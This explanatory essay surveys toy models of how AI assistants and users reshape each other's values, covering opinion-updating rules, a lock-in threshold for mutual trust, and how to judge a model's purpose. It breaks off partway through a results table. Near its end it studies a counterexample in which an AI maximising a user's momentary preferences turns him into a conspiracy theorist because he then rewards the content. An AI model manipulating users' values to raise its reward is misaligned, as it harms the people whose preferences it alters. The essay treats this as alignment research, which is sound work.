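# What toy models of human-AI value co-evolution can tell us about alignment decisions

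## What the models describe and which decisions they might inform

In human-AI value co-evolution, AI systems learn what people value while also influencing it, so each side changes the other. Researchers can study this process with toy models, often two or three equations, which leave out most of reality to isolate a few causes. They usually build these models out of concern about value lock-in, a state in which one set of values or beliefs dominates and no longer responds to reasons or to changed conditions. Some also draw design advice from their results. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind conclude from such a model that a personal assistant should give less weight to a user's past preferences when the user's circumstances change.

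There is evidence that AI systems influence people. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing alongside an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and a study in which short dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Experiments like these measure only AI's influence on people. They do not track how the changed people then affect the next round of training data, which the toy models try to work out.

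### The feedback loop

In this loop, a developer or the assistant itself builds a picture of people's values from text, ratings or conversation. The assistant then talks and acts according to that picture, which has some influence on its users' values. The next round of learning therefore uses data from people whom the assistant has already influenced. This is awkward for developers because, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment*, the system helps to produce the signals they want it to satisfy.

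For a single user with a single assistant, Tomašev and colleagues write the loop as two equations, the first for the user and the second for the AI:

$$\dot{V} = \alpha\,(M - V) + w_{learn}\,(E - V)$$

$$\dot{M} = \lambda\,(V - M)$$

Here $V$ stands for the user's values, as a list of numbers with one number per dimension of value. $M$ is the assistant's estimate of those values, on the same scale. $E$ is the set of values that would serve the user best under current social conditions, and a dot over a letter means its rate of change over time. The three remaining symbols are speeds. The learning weight $w_{learn}$ is how fast the user adapts through their own experience of the world, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant revises its estimate. The last one, $\alpha$, is the influence strength: how far the assistant pulls the user toward the values it attributes to them. (The authors call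 it "alignment strength" and concede that this usage is not standard.)

Each term is a speed multiplied by a gap. Suppose $V$, $M$ and $E$ all start at 0, then conditions change and $E$ jumps to 1. With the paper's default settings, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $w_{learn} = 0.05$, and discrete time steps, the user covers 5% of the distance in the first step, reaching 0.05, while the assistant's estimate stays at 0. From the second step on, that outdated estimate pulls the user back slightly at each step. The user needs 25 steps to get halfway, compared with 14 without an assistant.

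If $E$ then stays fixed, the user and the assistant both eventually reach it. In this pair of equations, the assistant delays change without blocking it, and a lasting gap appears only if $E$ keeps moving. The set-up also assumes that $E$ is worth reaching. The paper acknowledges that its model cannot distinguish a healthy change in social norms from a harmful one, such as an erosion of human rights. If the change is harmful, holding people back might protect them.

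### Four families of model

The pair above is a dynamical model, a set of equations for how quantities such as average values change over time. Other dynamical models track quantities close to values. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, apply much the same two-part structure to writing style. Each author moves some fraction of the way toward a blend of the language model's style and their own preferred style, and the language model keeps part of its old style and takes the rest from what authors write. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, use three equations, for human cognitive capacity, the quality of available data and the capability of AI models. They vary how much thinking people hand over to AI. All three quantities can grow together when people hand over little, but when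 people hand over a lot, cognitive capacity and data quality decline and the AI settles into a low-diversity state.

An agent-based model simulates many individuals who each follow stated rules and together produce a group outcome. Tomašev and colleagues also run their equations in this form, by default with 1,000 user-assistant pairs, 60 dimensions of value and 10,000 steps. This version adds some random drift to each user's values and a pull toward the average of their neighbours in a social network. The researchers can use the simulation to test the effects of sudden shocks and different networks, which are harder to work out with formulas.

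In models of evolutionary selection, by contrast, the mix of types shifts over generations, and no individual has to change its mind. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) follows lineages of AI systems, which are families that share weights, training methods and infrastructure. Each copy either spends part of its resources on helping people or puts everything into replication. Occasionally a shock hits a whole lineage at once, and people restore some of the copies, preferably those that helped them. Helping people therefore works as a kind of insurance. In one example, shocks strike in 5% of training cycles, helping takes 10% of a copy's resources, people always restore the right copies and AI systems cannot restore themselves. Selection then favours lineages that help half of the time, which is the shock rate divided by the share of resources that helping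 takes. AI behaviour in turn raises or lowers the growth of the human population.

In the last family, language models simulate the people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, gave 100 copies of a small GPT model opinions taken from an online debate forum and had them repeatedly consult an "authority", another copy of the same model, which formed its views by summarising theirs. The language model's response to the prompt determines how each agent's opinion changes. *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026) places such agents in a simulated economy, where their opinions shift with what they do and what happens to them. According to the paper, their opinions do not yet fully influence the economy in return.

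### The decisions at stake

A developer could take these models to bear on at least four choices.

One decision is whether to build a shared assistant that gives every user the same view or personal assistants that tailor their view to each user. Thejaswi and colleagues compare the two directly. In their model, a shared system can draw authors toward a common style, and this effect is stronger the harder authors try to conform, whereas personalised systems can keep authors distinct indefinitely. Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful about personalisation, which they say replaces one big echo chamber with many small ones. I don't think these findings contradict each other, because the two groups look at different outcomes.

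Thejaswi and colleagues measure how much people differ from one another, while Qiu and colleagues ask whether people can still reach the truth. A population of individuals who each hear their own errors repeated back would do well on diversity and badly on truth. The formula in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* also implies that personal assistants carry less risk of lock-in than the echo-chamber remark suggests. Lock-in to a false belief occurs when the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the AI, exceeds 1. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough. With one user, at least one side has to give the other's view more weight than its own for lock-in to occur.

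When developers pick a training method, they also implicitly choose how strongly to hold to past preferences. Kanwal and Tran, summarising earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, note that learning from demonstrations favours a person's early preferences, training on human feedback favours judgements made after the interaction, and recommender systems favour whatever engages people right now. The closest quantity in the two equations is $\alpha$, but it doesn't correspond neatly to any setting that a developer controls. Tomašev and colleagues describe it as a proxy both for how closely the assistant keeps to its record of the user and for how compelling it is in conversation. An assistant could carry out a user's recorded wishes exactly without persuading the user of anything, so a result about $\alpha$ does not translate directly into advice about how much an assistant should remember.

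Another decision is how often to retrain on user data. For a personal assistant, this corresponds to $\lambda$, and a higher $\lambda$ leaves the assistant with a less outdated picture of its user. For a shared system, Thejaswi and colleagues find that retraining on authors' own writing shifts the common style but, if everyone conforms to the same degree, leaves the differences between authors unchanged. More frequent retraining may therefore help an assistant keep up with its users without affecting the diversity among them.

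The last choice is whether to discount feedback that the AI itself has shaped. Qiu and colleagues attribute the problem to double counting. A user picks up a belief from the AI, the AI treats that belief in the user's feedback as new evidence, and the user then hears it again from what looks like an independent source. A developer could give such feedback less weight, if anyone could identify it. The two equations don't include this correction, since $M$ moves toward the whole of $V$, including any part that came from the assistant. Alternatively, a developer could keep some data that the AI has not influenced. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports that, in repeated language-model training, a relatively small amount of real data stabilises the process even when AI-generated data are abundant.

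### Seven purposes and three uses

Whether a toy model can support any of these decisions depends on what the model is for. Methodologists in social simulation, which studies societies by simulating their members, have argued that people should judge a model by how well it serves a declared purpose, rather than by how closely it resembles the world. They insist that a modeller who wants to use it for a second purpose must justify it again, because each purpose carries different risks of error. A model used to illustrate an idea may work only under an unusual combination of settings, while one that explains known data may have been fitted to the noise in them, in which case it will do poorly on unseen data.

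A well-known case is the world model that a group of academics published in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. It showed how delayed feedback between population, industry and resources could end in collapse. The group wrote that its graphs were not exact predictions, but many readers took them as predictions, and critics attacked them on that basis.

The methodologists distinguish seven purposes. For models of human-AI co-evolution, three uses matter most:

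- An existence proof uses a model to show that an outcome can follow from stated assumptions.
- A mechanism illustration uses a model to show how a cause produces an effect, and in which direction.
- A forecast uses a model to state, before the data are known, what will happen and by how much.

| Purpose | What the modeller has to deliver | Closest use here |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Reliable, usefully accurate statements about data not yet known | Forecast |
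| Explanation | A possible causal chain that ends in outcomes matching observed data | Mechanism illustration, with data to match |
| Theoretical exposition | General findings about how a set of mechanisms behaves, after attempts to refute them | Mechanism illustration; existence proof if the finding is a counterexample |
| Illustration | One clear example of an idea | Existence proof |
| Description | A record of what matters in one observed case | None |
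| Analogy | An informal way of thinking about something else | None |
| Social learning | A shared understanding among the people who build the model together | None |

The word "illustration" has two senses here. In the list of seven, it means a single example, which can show that something is possible. A mechanism illustration involves a stronger claim about which way an effect runs, and one example cannot establish that in general.

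Some authors state which use they intend. Wu and colleagues want to give an existence proof that feedback alone can produce distinct kinds of behaviour. Lo and Zhao ask readers to treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts. Tomašev and colleagues are looking for mechanisms, and hope to identify which design choices matter and the direction of their effects. When they advise developers, they also assume that the direction found in the model holds for real users.

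All of this depends on the updating rule, the formula by which a simulated person changes a belief or value after meeting other people or an AI. In the two equations above the rule is linear, so the pull on a person grows in proportion to the gap between their value and the other's. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that real people sometimes polarise or hold their views more firmly when pushed, and that this could strengthen or weaken the lock-in they find. If the result changes with the updating rule, the model can still support an existence proof, which needs only one stated rule under which the outcome occurs, though the proof is of little interest if nobody behaves that way. A mechanism illustration needs the direction of the effect to stay the same under other plausible rules, a property called robustness. A forecast needs a rule close to how people really change, with accurate numbers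 in it.

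## How the assumed updating rule changes the answer

Social scientists have studied linear updating rules, like the one in the two equations for a user and an assistant, since the 1950s. These rules raise a question that the political scientist Robert Axelrod posed in 1997: if people become more alike when they interact, why don't all differences between them eventually disappear? *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017), a review of the field, opens with that question. Many of the answers replace the updating rule, for instance by letting people ignore or resist views far from their own. Changing the rule in this way can reverse the advice a developer would draw from a model.

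### Four updating rules

The simplest rule is averaging. It usually carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who used it in 1974 to describe how experts might pool their opinions. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, write this as

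$$x_i(t+1) = a_{i1}x_1(t) + a_{i2}x_2(t) + \dots + a_{in}x_n(t)$$

where $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $t$ and $a_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$. Each person's weights add up to 1 and can include a weight on their own current opinion. If every pair of people has someone to whom they both give weight, the group always approaches agreement. The pull $\alpha(M-V)$ in the equations of Tomašev and colleagues is the same rule in continuous time, with the assistant as the only other party.

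Friedkin and Johnsen added an anchor, a fixed weight $g_i$ that each person keeps on the opinion they started with:

$$x_i(t+1) = g_i\,x_i(0) + (1-g_i)\,[a_{i1}x_1(t) + \dots + a_{in}x_n(t)]$$

When $g_i = 0$ for everyone, the rule reduces to plain averaging. With anchors, full agreement becomes rare. In one of their examples, four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85, and the third person stays at 75 throughout. They end at about 60, 60, 75 and 75. With the same weights but no anchors, all four would end at 75. Thejaswi and colleagues use a rule of this kind for writing style, with each author's own preferred style as the anchor.

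Under bounded confidence, people ignore views that are too far from their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, each person moves to the plain average of all opinions within a set distance, including their own. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 3*, a teaching script by Paul Smaldino, uses a simpler version for two people that goes back to Deffuant and colleagues. A person with opinion $x$ who hears opinion $y$ updates as follows:

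$$x \leftarrow \begin{cases} x + k\,(y-x) & \text{if } |y-x| < d\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of the distance the person moves and $d$ is the confidence limit. Under this rule, whom a person listens to depends on everyone's current position, so the rule is nonlinear and much harder to analyse with formulas. Hegselmann and Krause therefore study it largely by simulation.

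Repulsion goes one step further. People still move toward views within the limit, but they move away from views beyond it:

$$x \leftarrow \begin{cases} x + k\,(y-x) & \text{if } |y-x| < d\\ x - k\,(y-x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Repeated repulsion would eventually carry opinions off the scale, so modellers usually stop them at its ends.

### Two camps and one assistant

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Two equally large camps of users hold opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They don't talk to each other, only to an assistant. A shared assistant always states the average, 0.5, and the pull per round is 0.2. A personal assistant instead repeats each user's own view back to them. The gap between the camps is 0.6 at the start, and after ten rounds it is as follows:

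| Updating rule | Gap with a shared assistant | Gap with personal assistants | Effect of switching to personal assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.06 | 0.6 | Wider gap |
| Averaging with an anchor | 0.48 | 0.6 | Slightly wider gap |
| Bounded confidence, limit 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No change |
| Repulsion beyond 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Narrower gap |

Under averaging, each camp moves a fifth of its remaining distance to 0.5 in every round. The gap between the camps therefore shrinks by 20% each round, from 0.6 at the start to about 0.06 after ten rounds ($0.6 \times 0.8^{10}$).

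Under anchoring, suppose users put a weight of 0.8 on their first opinion and 0.2 on the assistant's statement. The lower camp moves to $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.26$ and the upper camp to 0.74. Both camps get there in the first round and stay there, because neither their first opinions nor the assistant's statement ever changes.

Both camps of users start 0.3 away from the assistant. With a confidence limit of 0.25, they ignore it. If views more than 0.25 away repel them instead, they move to 0.14 and 0.86 in the first round and reach the two ends of the scale by the third, even though the assistant states a moderate view throughout.

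The personal assistant leaves the gap at 0.6 under all four rules, because a person who hears their own view doesn't change it. A developer who wanted to reduce disagreement would choose the shared assistant under averaging or anchoring and the personal one under repulsion. Under bounded confidence, the choice would make no difference. The example doesn't show whether reducing disagreement is a good aim, since the shared assistant narrows the gap by drawing everyone toward 0.5 and the example gives no reason to think 0.5 is the right answer.

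The result also depends on the confidence limit. If the limit is 0.35 rather than 0.25, both camps are close enough to the assistant to listen to it, and the gap shrinks to 0.06, as it does under averaging. The gap also shrinks to 0.06 under repulsion if people only start to back away at 0.35. These three rules then give the same result, although their results differ about as much as they can when the limit is 0.25.

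### Changing a number and changing the formula

If raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.35 changes the result, the result is sensitive to a parameter. If the result changes when "move away from distant views" replaces "ignore distant views", it is sensitive to the model's structure, because the formula itself is different. Parameter sensitivity is easier to check, because a modeller can run the same model over a range of values. Alternative formulas don't form a range like this, so someone has to think of them.

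The "epistemic collapse" model that Wu and colleagues published in May 2026 is an example of the first kind. With some constants merged, its equations are:

$$\dot{H} = a(1-u) - b\,uH + r_H$$

$$\dot{Q} = cH - d\,uK + r_Q$$

$$\dot{K} = eQ - f\,uK + r_K$$

$H$ is human cognitive capacity, $Q$ is the quality of available data and $K$ is the capability of AI models. The share of thinking that people hand over to AI is $u$, between 0 and 1. The three $r$ terms stand for outside help, such as education, data curation and technical innovation, and the other letters are positive constants.

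Wu and colleagues identify a third regime between the growth at low $u$ and the decline at high $u$. When $u$ is moderate and there is enough outside help, all three quantities level off in what the paper calls a fragile equilibrium.

The first equation is enough to see how one number produces these different pictures. Setting $\dot{H}$ to zero gives the level at which human capacity comes to rest:

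$$H^* = \frac{a(1-u) + r_H}{b\,u}$$

Suppose that $a = b$, there is no outside help and capacity $H$ starts at 1. If people hand over 10% of their thinking, capacity rises to 9. At 50% it stays at 1, and at 90% it falls to about 0.11. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore use the same equation and disagree only about the value of $u$.

The equations that Wu and colleagues simulate also have no critical value of $u$ at which the good equilibrium loses its stability and the system moves to the bad one, although the paper describes one. For any fixed $u$ above 0, the equations are linear and have a single resting point, which is always stable. Human capacity settles by itself, and the other two quantities form a damping loop in which more capable AI lowers data quality, which in turn holds back the AI. More reliance on AI lowers the resting point gradually. The paper places its threshold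 where the curve for data quality changes most sharply, but the curve declines steadily and only bends there. A regulator who took the threshold for the start of a sudden collapse might conclude that reliance is harmless up to that point, which the model doesn't support.

Testing every value of $u$ would not test the form of the equations. Both terms that contain $u$ in the first equation reduce human capacity, so handing over work to AI can never build capacity in this model, whatever the parameter values. A modeller would need different equations to study what happens if some people learn from working with AI, or rely on it less once they notice that quality is falling. Wu and colleagues state that they have not validated the model quantitatively.

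The two kinds of sensitivity are easier to compare in opinion models. The Cultural Evolution Society script starts with opinions spread randomly between 0 and 1 and pairs people up at random. Under bounded confidence, people move toward views within a set limit of their own and ignore more distant ones. The outcome is sensitive to this parameter. A limit of 0.3 usually leads to consensus, a limit of 0.2 to two or three clusters, and a limit of 0.1 to four or five. At 0.4, nearly everyone agrees, apart from a few people who keep extreme views. The outcome is also sensitive to the updating rule. If people move away from distant views instead of ignoring them, the same limit of 0.4 quickly splits the population into two camps of similar size at opposite ends of the scale. When opinions start closer to the middle, bounded confidence cannot produce this split at any limit, because people who only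 move toward each other cannot leave the range in which they started.

The line between the two kinds of sensitivity depends partly on how the modeller writes the rule. In *Polarization on Social Media* (2024), Keijzer, Mäs and Flache cover several rules with one formula:

$$x \leftarrow x + p\,(1 - \gamma\,|y-x|)\,(y-x)$$

Here $p$ is how persuasive a message is, and $\gamma$ is how quickly its influence fades with distance. With $\gamma = 0$, the formula is plain averaging. With $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, distant views have less influence but still attract. With $\gamma$ above 1, views further away than $1/\gamma$ repel. Whether people are attracted or repelled therefore depends on the size of $\gamma$, which researchers can estimate from data. The formula can't represent an anchor, because it has no term for anyone's first opinion.

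In the two-camp example, replacing the abrupt rule with this smooth formula slows the effect of a shared assistant but doesn't change its direction. With $\gamma = 4$, repulsion again starts at 0.25, and the shared assistant still drives the camps to the ends of the scale, but in seven rounds instead of three. When repulsion starts at 0.35, the assistant still brings the camps together, but the gap after ten rounds is about 0.33 instead of 0.06, because the pull is weak just inside the threshold.

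### Personalisation under rival rules

Mäs and Bischofberger (2015) studied this kind of disagreement for online social networks. They asked whether personalisation, which shows users more content from like-minded people, makes opinions more polarised. The answer depends on which updating rule the modeller assumes, and *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2022) describes what the competing rules imply.

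Under the repulsion rule, which Keijzer and Mäs call rejection, personalisation reduces polarisation because users rarely meet the distant views that would repel them. Users with the most extreme opinions mostly hear from others who are similar but slightly less extreme, which gradually pulls them toward the middle.

The four above leave out the other rule, reinforcement, under which two people who lean the same way make each other more extreme. One explanation is that people exchange arguments as well as positions. Someone who mildly favours a policy hears new arguments for it from a like-minded friend and comes to favour it more strongly. Contact with the other side supplies opposing arguments and moderates their view. Under this rule, personalisation increases polarisation because it replaces moderating contacts with reinforcing ones.

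Reinforcement also overturns the one result that stayed the same throughout the two-camp example. A personal assistant that agrees with its user may well supply fresh arguments for the user's view. Suppose each round moves users a fifth of the remaining way to the nearer end of the scale. The gap between the camps grows from 0.6 to about 0.96 in ten rounds, almost as wide as the gap the shared assistant produces under repulsion. Two developers who both worry about polarisation could therefore build opposite products if one expects agreement to harden users' views and the other expects disagreement to do so.

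The size of the effect may also be hard to guess. Keijzer and Mäs, citing the 2015 work, note that the tendency to interact with similar people has a nonlinear effect on polarisation. If a network is already close to a tipping point, a small increase in this tendency could push it over. Facebook's algorithms could therefore do harm even though researchers found that they add less to this tendency than users' own choices do.

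In a simulation in *Polarization on Social Media*, the effect of personalisation depends on the repulsion threshold, which is how far apart two users' opinions must be before they repel each other. Fifty users start with random opinions, and each hears only from a bubble of the users most similar to them. The simulation is run with different bubble sizes and thresholds. In small bubbles, the threshold makes little difference unless it is quite low. When users can hear from about 80% of the others, a high threshold leads to consensus, and a lower one splits the population into two camps as far apart as possible. Removing personalisation can therefore produce the best outcome or the worst.

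*The Lock-in Hypothesis* treats belief change as Bayesian updating, in which people revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks* also simulates Bayesian users and reports that personalised recommendations slightly but significantly increased polarisation, so the effect doesn't require users to be irrational.

These results concern systems that select which people a user hears from. An assistant writes its own statements, and people may respond differently to a machine than to a political opponent. Still, developers of assistants also cannot use a model with a single updating rule to determine whether personalisation would help.

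### Why psychology has not settled on one rule

This is partly because researchers in different fields started from different analogies. *Analogies for modeling belief dynamics* (Olsson and Galesic, 2024) lists seven, including the spread of disease, magnetism, physical thresholds and Bayesian learning. Each captures something real but has its own weaknesses. Weighted averages are fairly easy to fit to data, but they can have so many adjustable weights that they fit the noise. Threshold models such as bounded confidence readily produce divided populations, but they assume, implausibly, that a person's threshold is the same for every topic and at all times. Bayesian updating sets a standard for how people should revise their beliefs, but people may not be able to meet it. The 2025 review *Opinion dynamics* sorts models by mechanism and finds that the same model often fits several categories.

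Experiments could in principle decide between the rules. Ample evidence shows that people move toward views they hear, but some experiments detect repulsion and others do not. *Polarization on Social Media* gives several reasons why repulsion is hard to test. It should only appear between people who disagree strongly, and a sample of college students may contain few such pairs. Nobody cares enough about a trivial topic to be repelled, and people may not move at all on a topic that matters a great deal to them. Someone already at the end of a survey scale cannot register a move further out. People also sometimes change what they say in public while their private opinion stays the same.

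Keijzer, Mäs and Flache tried to avoid some of these problems with two experiments on Facebook users in the Netherlands. In the first, 199 people recruited for their interest in politics gave their opinions on development aid and on tax deals with multinationals, before and after reading a short argument. On average they moved toward the argument, but the further it was from their initial opinion, the smaller the fraction of that distance they moved. The estimated distance at which attraction would turn into repulsion was about 80% of the length of the scale, and the evidence for any repulsion beyond it was weak.

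When these estimates were fed back into the simulation with fifty users, they implied that less personalisation would reduce polarisation. The shared assistant also does better in the two-camp example under these estimates. The estimated persuasiveness was about 0.21, close to the pull of 0.2 assumed there, and with repulsion starting at 0.8 the gap would shrink to about 0.11 in ten rounds. That projection assumes people would respond to the tenth message as they did to the first, which the experiment did not test.

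The second experiment gives less reason for confidence. Its 272 participants read short posts written by people from the first experiment, and their opinions changed no more than those of people who had read nothing. Messages that differ in length, source or quality may have different effects. If so, we can learn little about one kind of message from a number measured for another.

Wording also mattered in the first experiment. Some arguments used moral terms that tend to appeal to the left, such as harm and fairness, and others used terms that tend to appeal to the right, such as loyalty and authority. In the fitted model, readers moved toward an argument whose terms suited their politics, however far it was from their own view. An argument about harm and fairness pushed the most right-wing readers away, even if they had largely agreed with it beforehand. In a smaller follow-up a week later,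 the wording no longer made a clear difference. If the immediate effect is real, the same person can follow an averaging rule for one message and a repulsion rule for the next, and an assistant that chooses its own words would partly determine which rule applies.

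## Using a model as an existence proof

An existence proof holds even if other updating rules lead to different outcomes. The clearest example among the co-evolution models is in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, where Qiu and colleagues use a formal model to prove that people and an AI can settle permanently on a wrong answer even though all their data are honest and they make only one mistake in reasoning.

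### Counting the same evidence twice

In the model, $N$ agents try to estimate an unknown number $\mu$, such as the effect of a tax on employment. One agent is the AI and the other $N-1$ are its users. In each round, every agent makes its own observation, which equals $\mu$ plus random noise. The noise averages to zero, so no agent's data are biased.

Each agent keeps two estimates. Its private estimate is the plain average of its own observations, and its aggregate belief combines those observations with what it hears from other agents. Agents share only their aggregate beliefs, so a listener can't tell which part of a report comes from the speaker's own observations.

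The model measures confidence as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate. If the noise has a variance of 1, each observation adds 1 to the precision of the private estimate, so that precision is $t$ after $t$ rounds. Under Bayes' theorem, two independent estimates combine into an average weighted by their precisions, and the precisions add. For example, an estimate of 0 with precision 1 and an estimate of 10 with precision 3 combine to 7.5 with precision 4.

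Agents may also discount what they hear. A grid of numbers, the trust matrix, records how much each agent trusts each other agent. At a trust level of 0 an agent ignores the other's report, at 1 it takes the stated precision at face value, and at 0.3 it counts 30% of that precision. In the human-AI version, the AI trusts every user to the degree $\lambda_1$, every user trusts the AI to the degree $\lambda_2$, and users don't talk to each other. If $h_t$ is the precision of a user's aggregate belief in round $t$ and $a_t$ is the precision of the AI's, then

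$$h_{t+1} = (t+1) + \lambda_2\,a_t$$

$$a_{t+1} = (t+1) + (N-1)\,\lambda_1\,h_t$$

In both equations, $t+1$ is the agent's own evidence and the other term is what it takes from others.

The users' only mistake is to treat the AI as an independent source, which leads them to double-count evidence. A user's observation from round 1 becomes part of the AI's belief in round 2, and in round 3 the user counts it again as new evidence.

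Putting the second equation into the first shows what a full trip around this loop does to a user's confidence:

$$h_{t+2} = (t+2) + \lambda_2\,(t+1) + (N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2\,h_t$$

The first two terms come from the user's and the AI's own observations and grow linearly. The last term is the confidence users already had two rounds earlier, multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this factor is above 1, old confidence returns larger each time, so it grows exponentially and outpaces the linear growth from new observations.

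### The threshold

This is why the threshold for lock-in lies at

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$$

Below the threshold, every agent's belief converges on the truth. Above it, the probability of this is zero. Qiu and colleagues also ran 15 simulations at each of three settings. At 0.9, the beliefs approached the truth. At exactly 1, they tended toward the truth, but the agents were overconfident. At 1.1, every run settled on a wrong value.

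A small difference in trust is enough to cross the line. With 11 agents, one AI and ten users, mutual trust of 0.30 gives $10 \times 0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.9$, while mutual trust of 0.33 gives about 1.09. If all agents start with no evidence, the equations above give the following results:

| | Mutual trust 0.30 | Mutual trust 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ | 0.9 | 1.09 |
| User's precision after 100 rounds | about 1,060 | about 24,000 |
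| User's precision after 200 rounds | about 2,360 | about 1.8 million |
| Share of the user's own observations in their belief after 200 rounds | 8.5% | 0.01% |

After 200 rounds, the 11 agents have made 2,200 observations between them. At a trust of 0.30, users are slightly more confident than all 2,200 would justify, and at 0.33 they are as confident as if they had seen 1.8 million observations.

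The belief is wrong, not just overconfident, because early observations have gone around the loop more times than later ones. At a trust of 0.33, each round's observations end up with about 4% less weight than those of the round before. In the long run, the first 16 rounds carry about half the total weight and the first 54 carry 90%. The belief is then effectively an average over a limited number of early observations, and whatever error they contain never averages out.

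The theorem doesn't specify the size of this error, which is small in this example. If the noise in a single observation has a standard deviation of 1, the final belief typically misses the truth by about 0.05. Users would still be far too sure of themselves, since a precision of 1.8 million implies an error of about 0.0007. With full trust in both directions, the typical error rises to between a quarter and a third of the noise in one observation. Beliefs eventually become exactly right only when trust is below the threshold, but the error grows gradually from zero as trust rises past it, so a developer whose system sits slightly above the threshold might have little to fear from this mechanism alone. A mistake that all agents shared at the start would be more serious, because averaging over many agents wouldn't reduce it and later evidence would have little effect.

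The paper's main text states the theorem using $\hat\mu$, the symbol for the private estimate, but the proof in the appendix defines the error using $\hat\nu$, the aggregate belief. The theorem would be false for $\hat\mu$, because a plain average of unbiased observations converges on the truth however much anyone trusts the AI. The theorem is therefore about what people believe after listening to the AI, not what they would conclude from their own observations alone.

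### What the theorem proves

The theorem shows that lock-in can happen without malice or bad data. No one in the model lies, the AI has no agenda, and everyone combines reports by a sensible rule. The one false assumption, that the AI's view is independent of the users' views, is enough to cause lock-in. People and an AI who keep learning from each other and from honest observations may therefore never find the truth, however many observations they collect, contrary to what a developer might reasonably have hoped. Adding users doesn't necessarily help either, since at fixed levels of trust each additional user brings the system closer to the threshold.

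The model also shows that lock-in happens because the AI learns from beliefs it has already influenced and treats them as fresh evidence. Suppose instead that users told the AI only what they had observed themselves, or that the AI could work this out from their reports. A user's own observations would then enter their belief once directly and once more, at a discount, through the AI. With trust levels up to 1, no observation would count more than twice. Confidence would grow linearly, and beliefs would converge on the truth at any level of trust. This gives some support for discounting feedback that the AI has shaped.

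None of this shows that lock-in is likely. Showing that would require knowing the two trust levels in real systems, which Qiu and colleagues don't estimate. Their paper also contains a simulation with language models and a test on chat data, but the theorem doesn't depend on either.

The paper does call lock-in to a false belief "inevitable" when there is a feedback loop and moderate mutual trust. That is correct inside the model, where the probability of reaching the truth is zero above the trust threshold. Outside the model, lock-in would be inevitable only if people also behaved like the model's users, who never work out that the AI has been learning from them. The short statement of the hypothesis at the start of the paper goes further, claiming that the feedback loop "will eventually" lead a population to false beliefs, without mentioning a threshold.

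In particular, users in the model don't lose trust in an AI that turns out to be wrong. After 10,000 rounds, a user's private average would typically be within 0.01 of the truth, while the aggregate belief in the example above would still be off by about 0.05. Anyone who compared the two would have good reason to listen to the AI less. An extension in the appendix allows trust to differ between users and change slowly over time, but it requires the sum of the products of mutual trust to stay some margin above 1. It therefore doesn't cover users who stop trusting the AI because it was wrong.

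Having many users also doesn't guarantee that the threshold is crossed. Qiu and colleagues call the threshold a relatively weak condition because a large group can cross it with little trust. But they warn in a footnote that very large groups don't automatically cross it, since people tend to trust each source less as the group grows. For example, a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends.

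If both trust levels stay at 0.001 while the number of users reaches 5 million, the product is 5, far above the threshold. If the AI instead gives each user a weight of 1 divided by the number of users, all users together count as much as one fully trusted source. The number of users then cancels out and the product is $\lambda_2$, so lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than they trust themselves, however many users there are. A real system could be closer to either case, depending on how training combines feedback from many people, which the model takes as given.

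The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer, $\mu$. Qiu and colleagues are concerned about harmful values too, but a question about values may have no true $\mu$ for the group to miss. Early opinions would still get most of the weight in that case, but whether that is bad would depend on what those opinions were and on whether people had good reasons to revise them later.

### Refuting a general claim

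A single model can disprove a claim about all cases, just as one black swan disproves "all swans are white", however rare black swans are. One such claim in AI alignment is that optimising for users' preferences is safe, because an AI that aims to please people by their own standards would have no reason to change them in ways they object to.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) constructs counterexamples to this claim. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard framework in which an AI chooses an action at each step, the action affects what happens next, and a reward function scores the result. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The usual framework has one fixed reward function, but the paper lets the person's reward function change over time, including in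 response to what the AI does. The same action can then score differently depending on which version of the person judges it.

In one of their examples, an AI decides at each step whether to show a user called Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In his natural state Bob gives the conspiracy content a score of −100, and once he is a conspiracy theorist he gives it +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0. If the AI shows the content at all $H$ steps and Bob judges each step as he experiences it, the total is

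$$-100 + 100\,(H-1) = 100\,(H-2)$$

Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one is a loss over one step, breaks even over two, and is the AI's best option over three or more. It satisfies Bob's preferences at every step except the first, but Bob as he was at the start would not have wanted any of it.

The obvious response is to let a different version of Bob be the judge. Over ten steps, starting from his natural state, this leads to the following behaviour:

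| What the AI maximises or requires | What it does | Total score |
|---|---|---|
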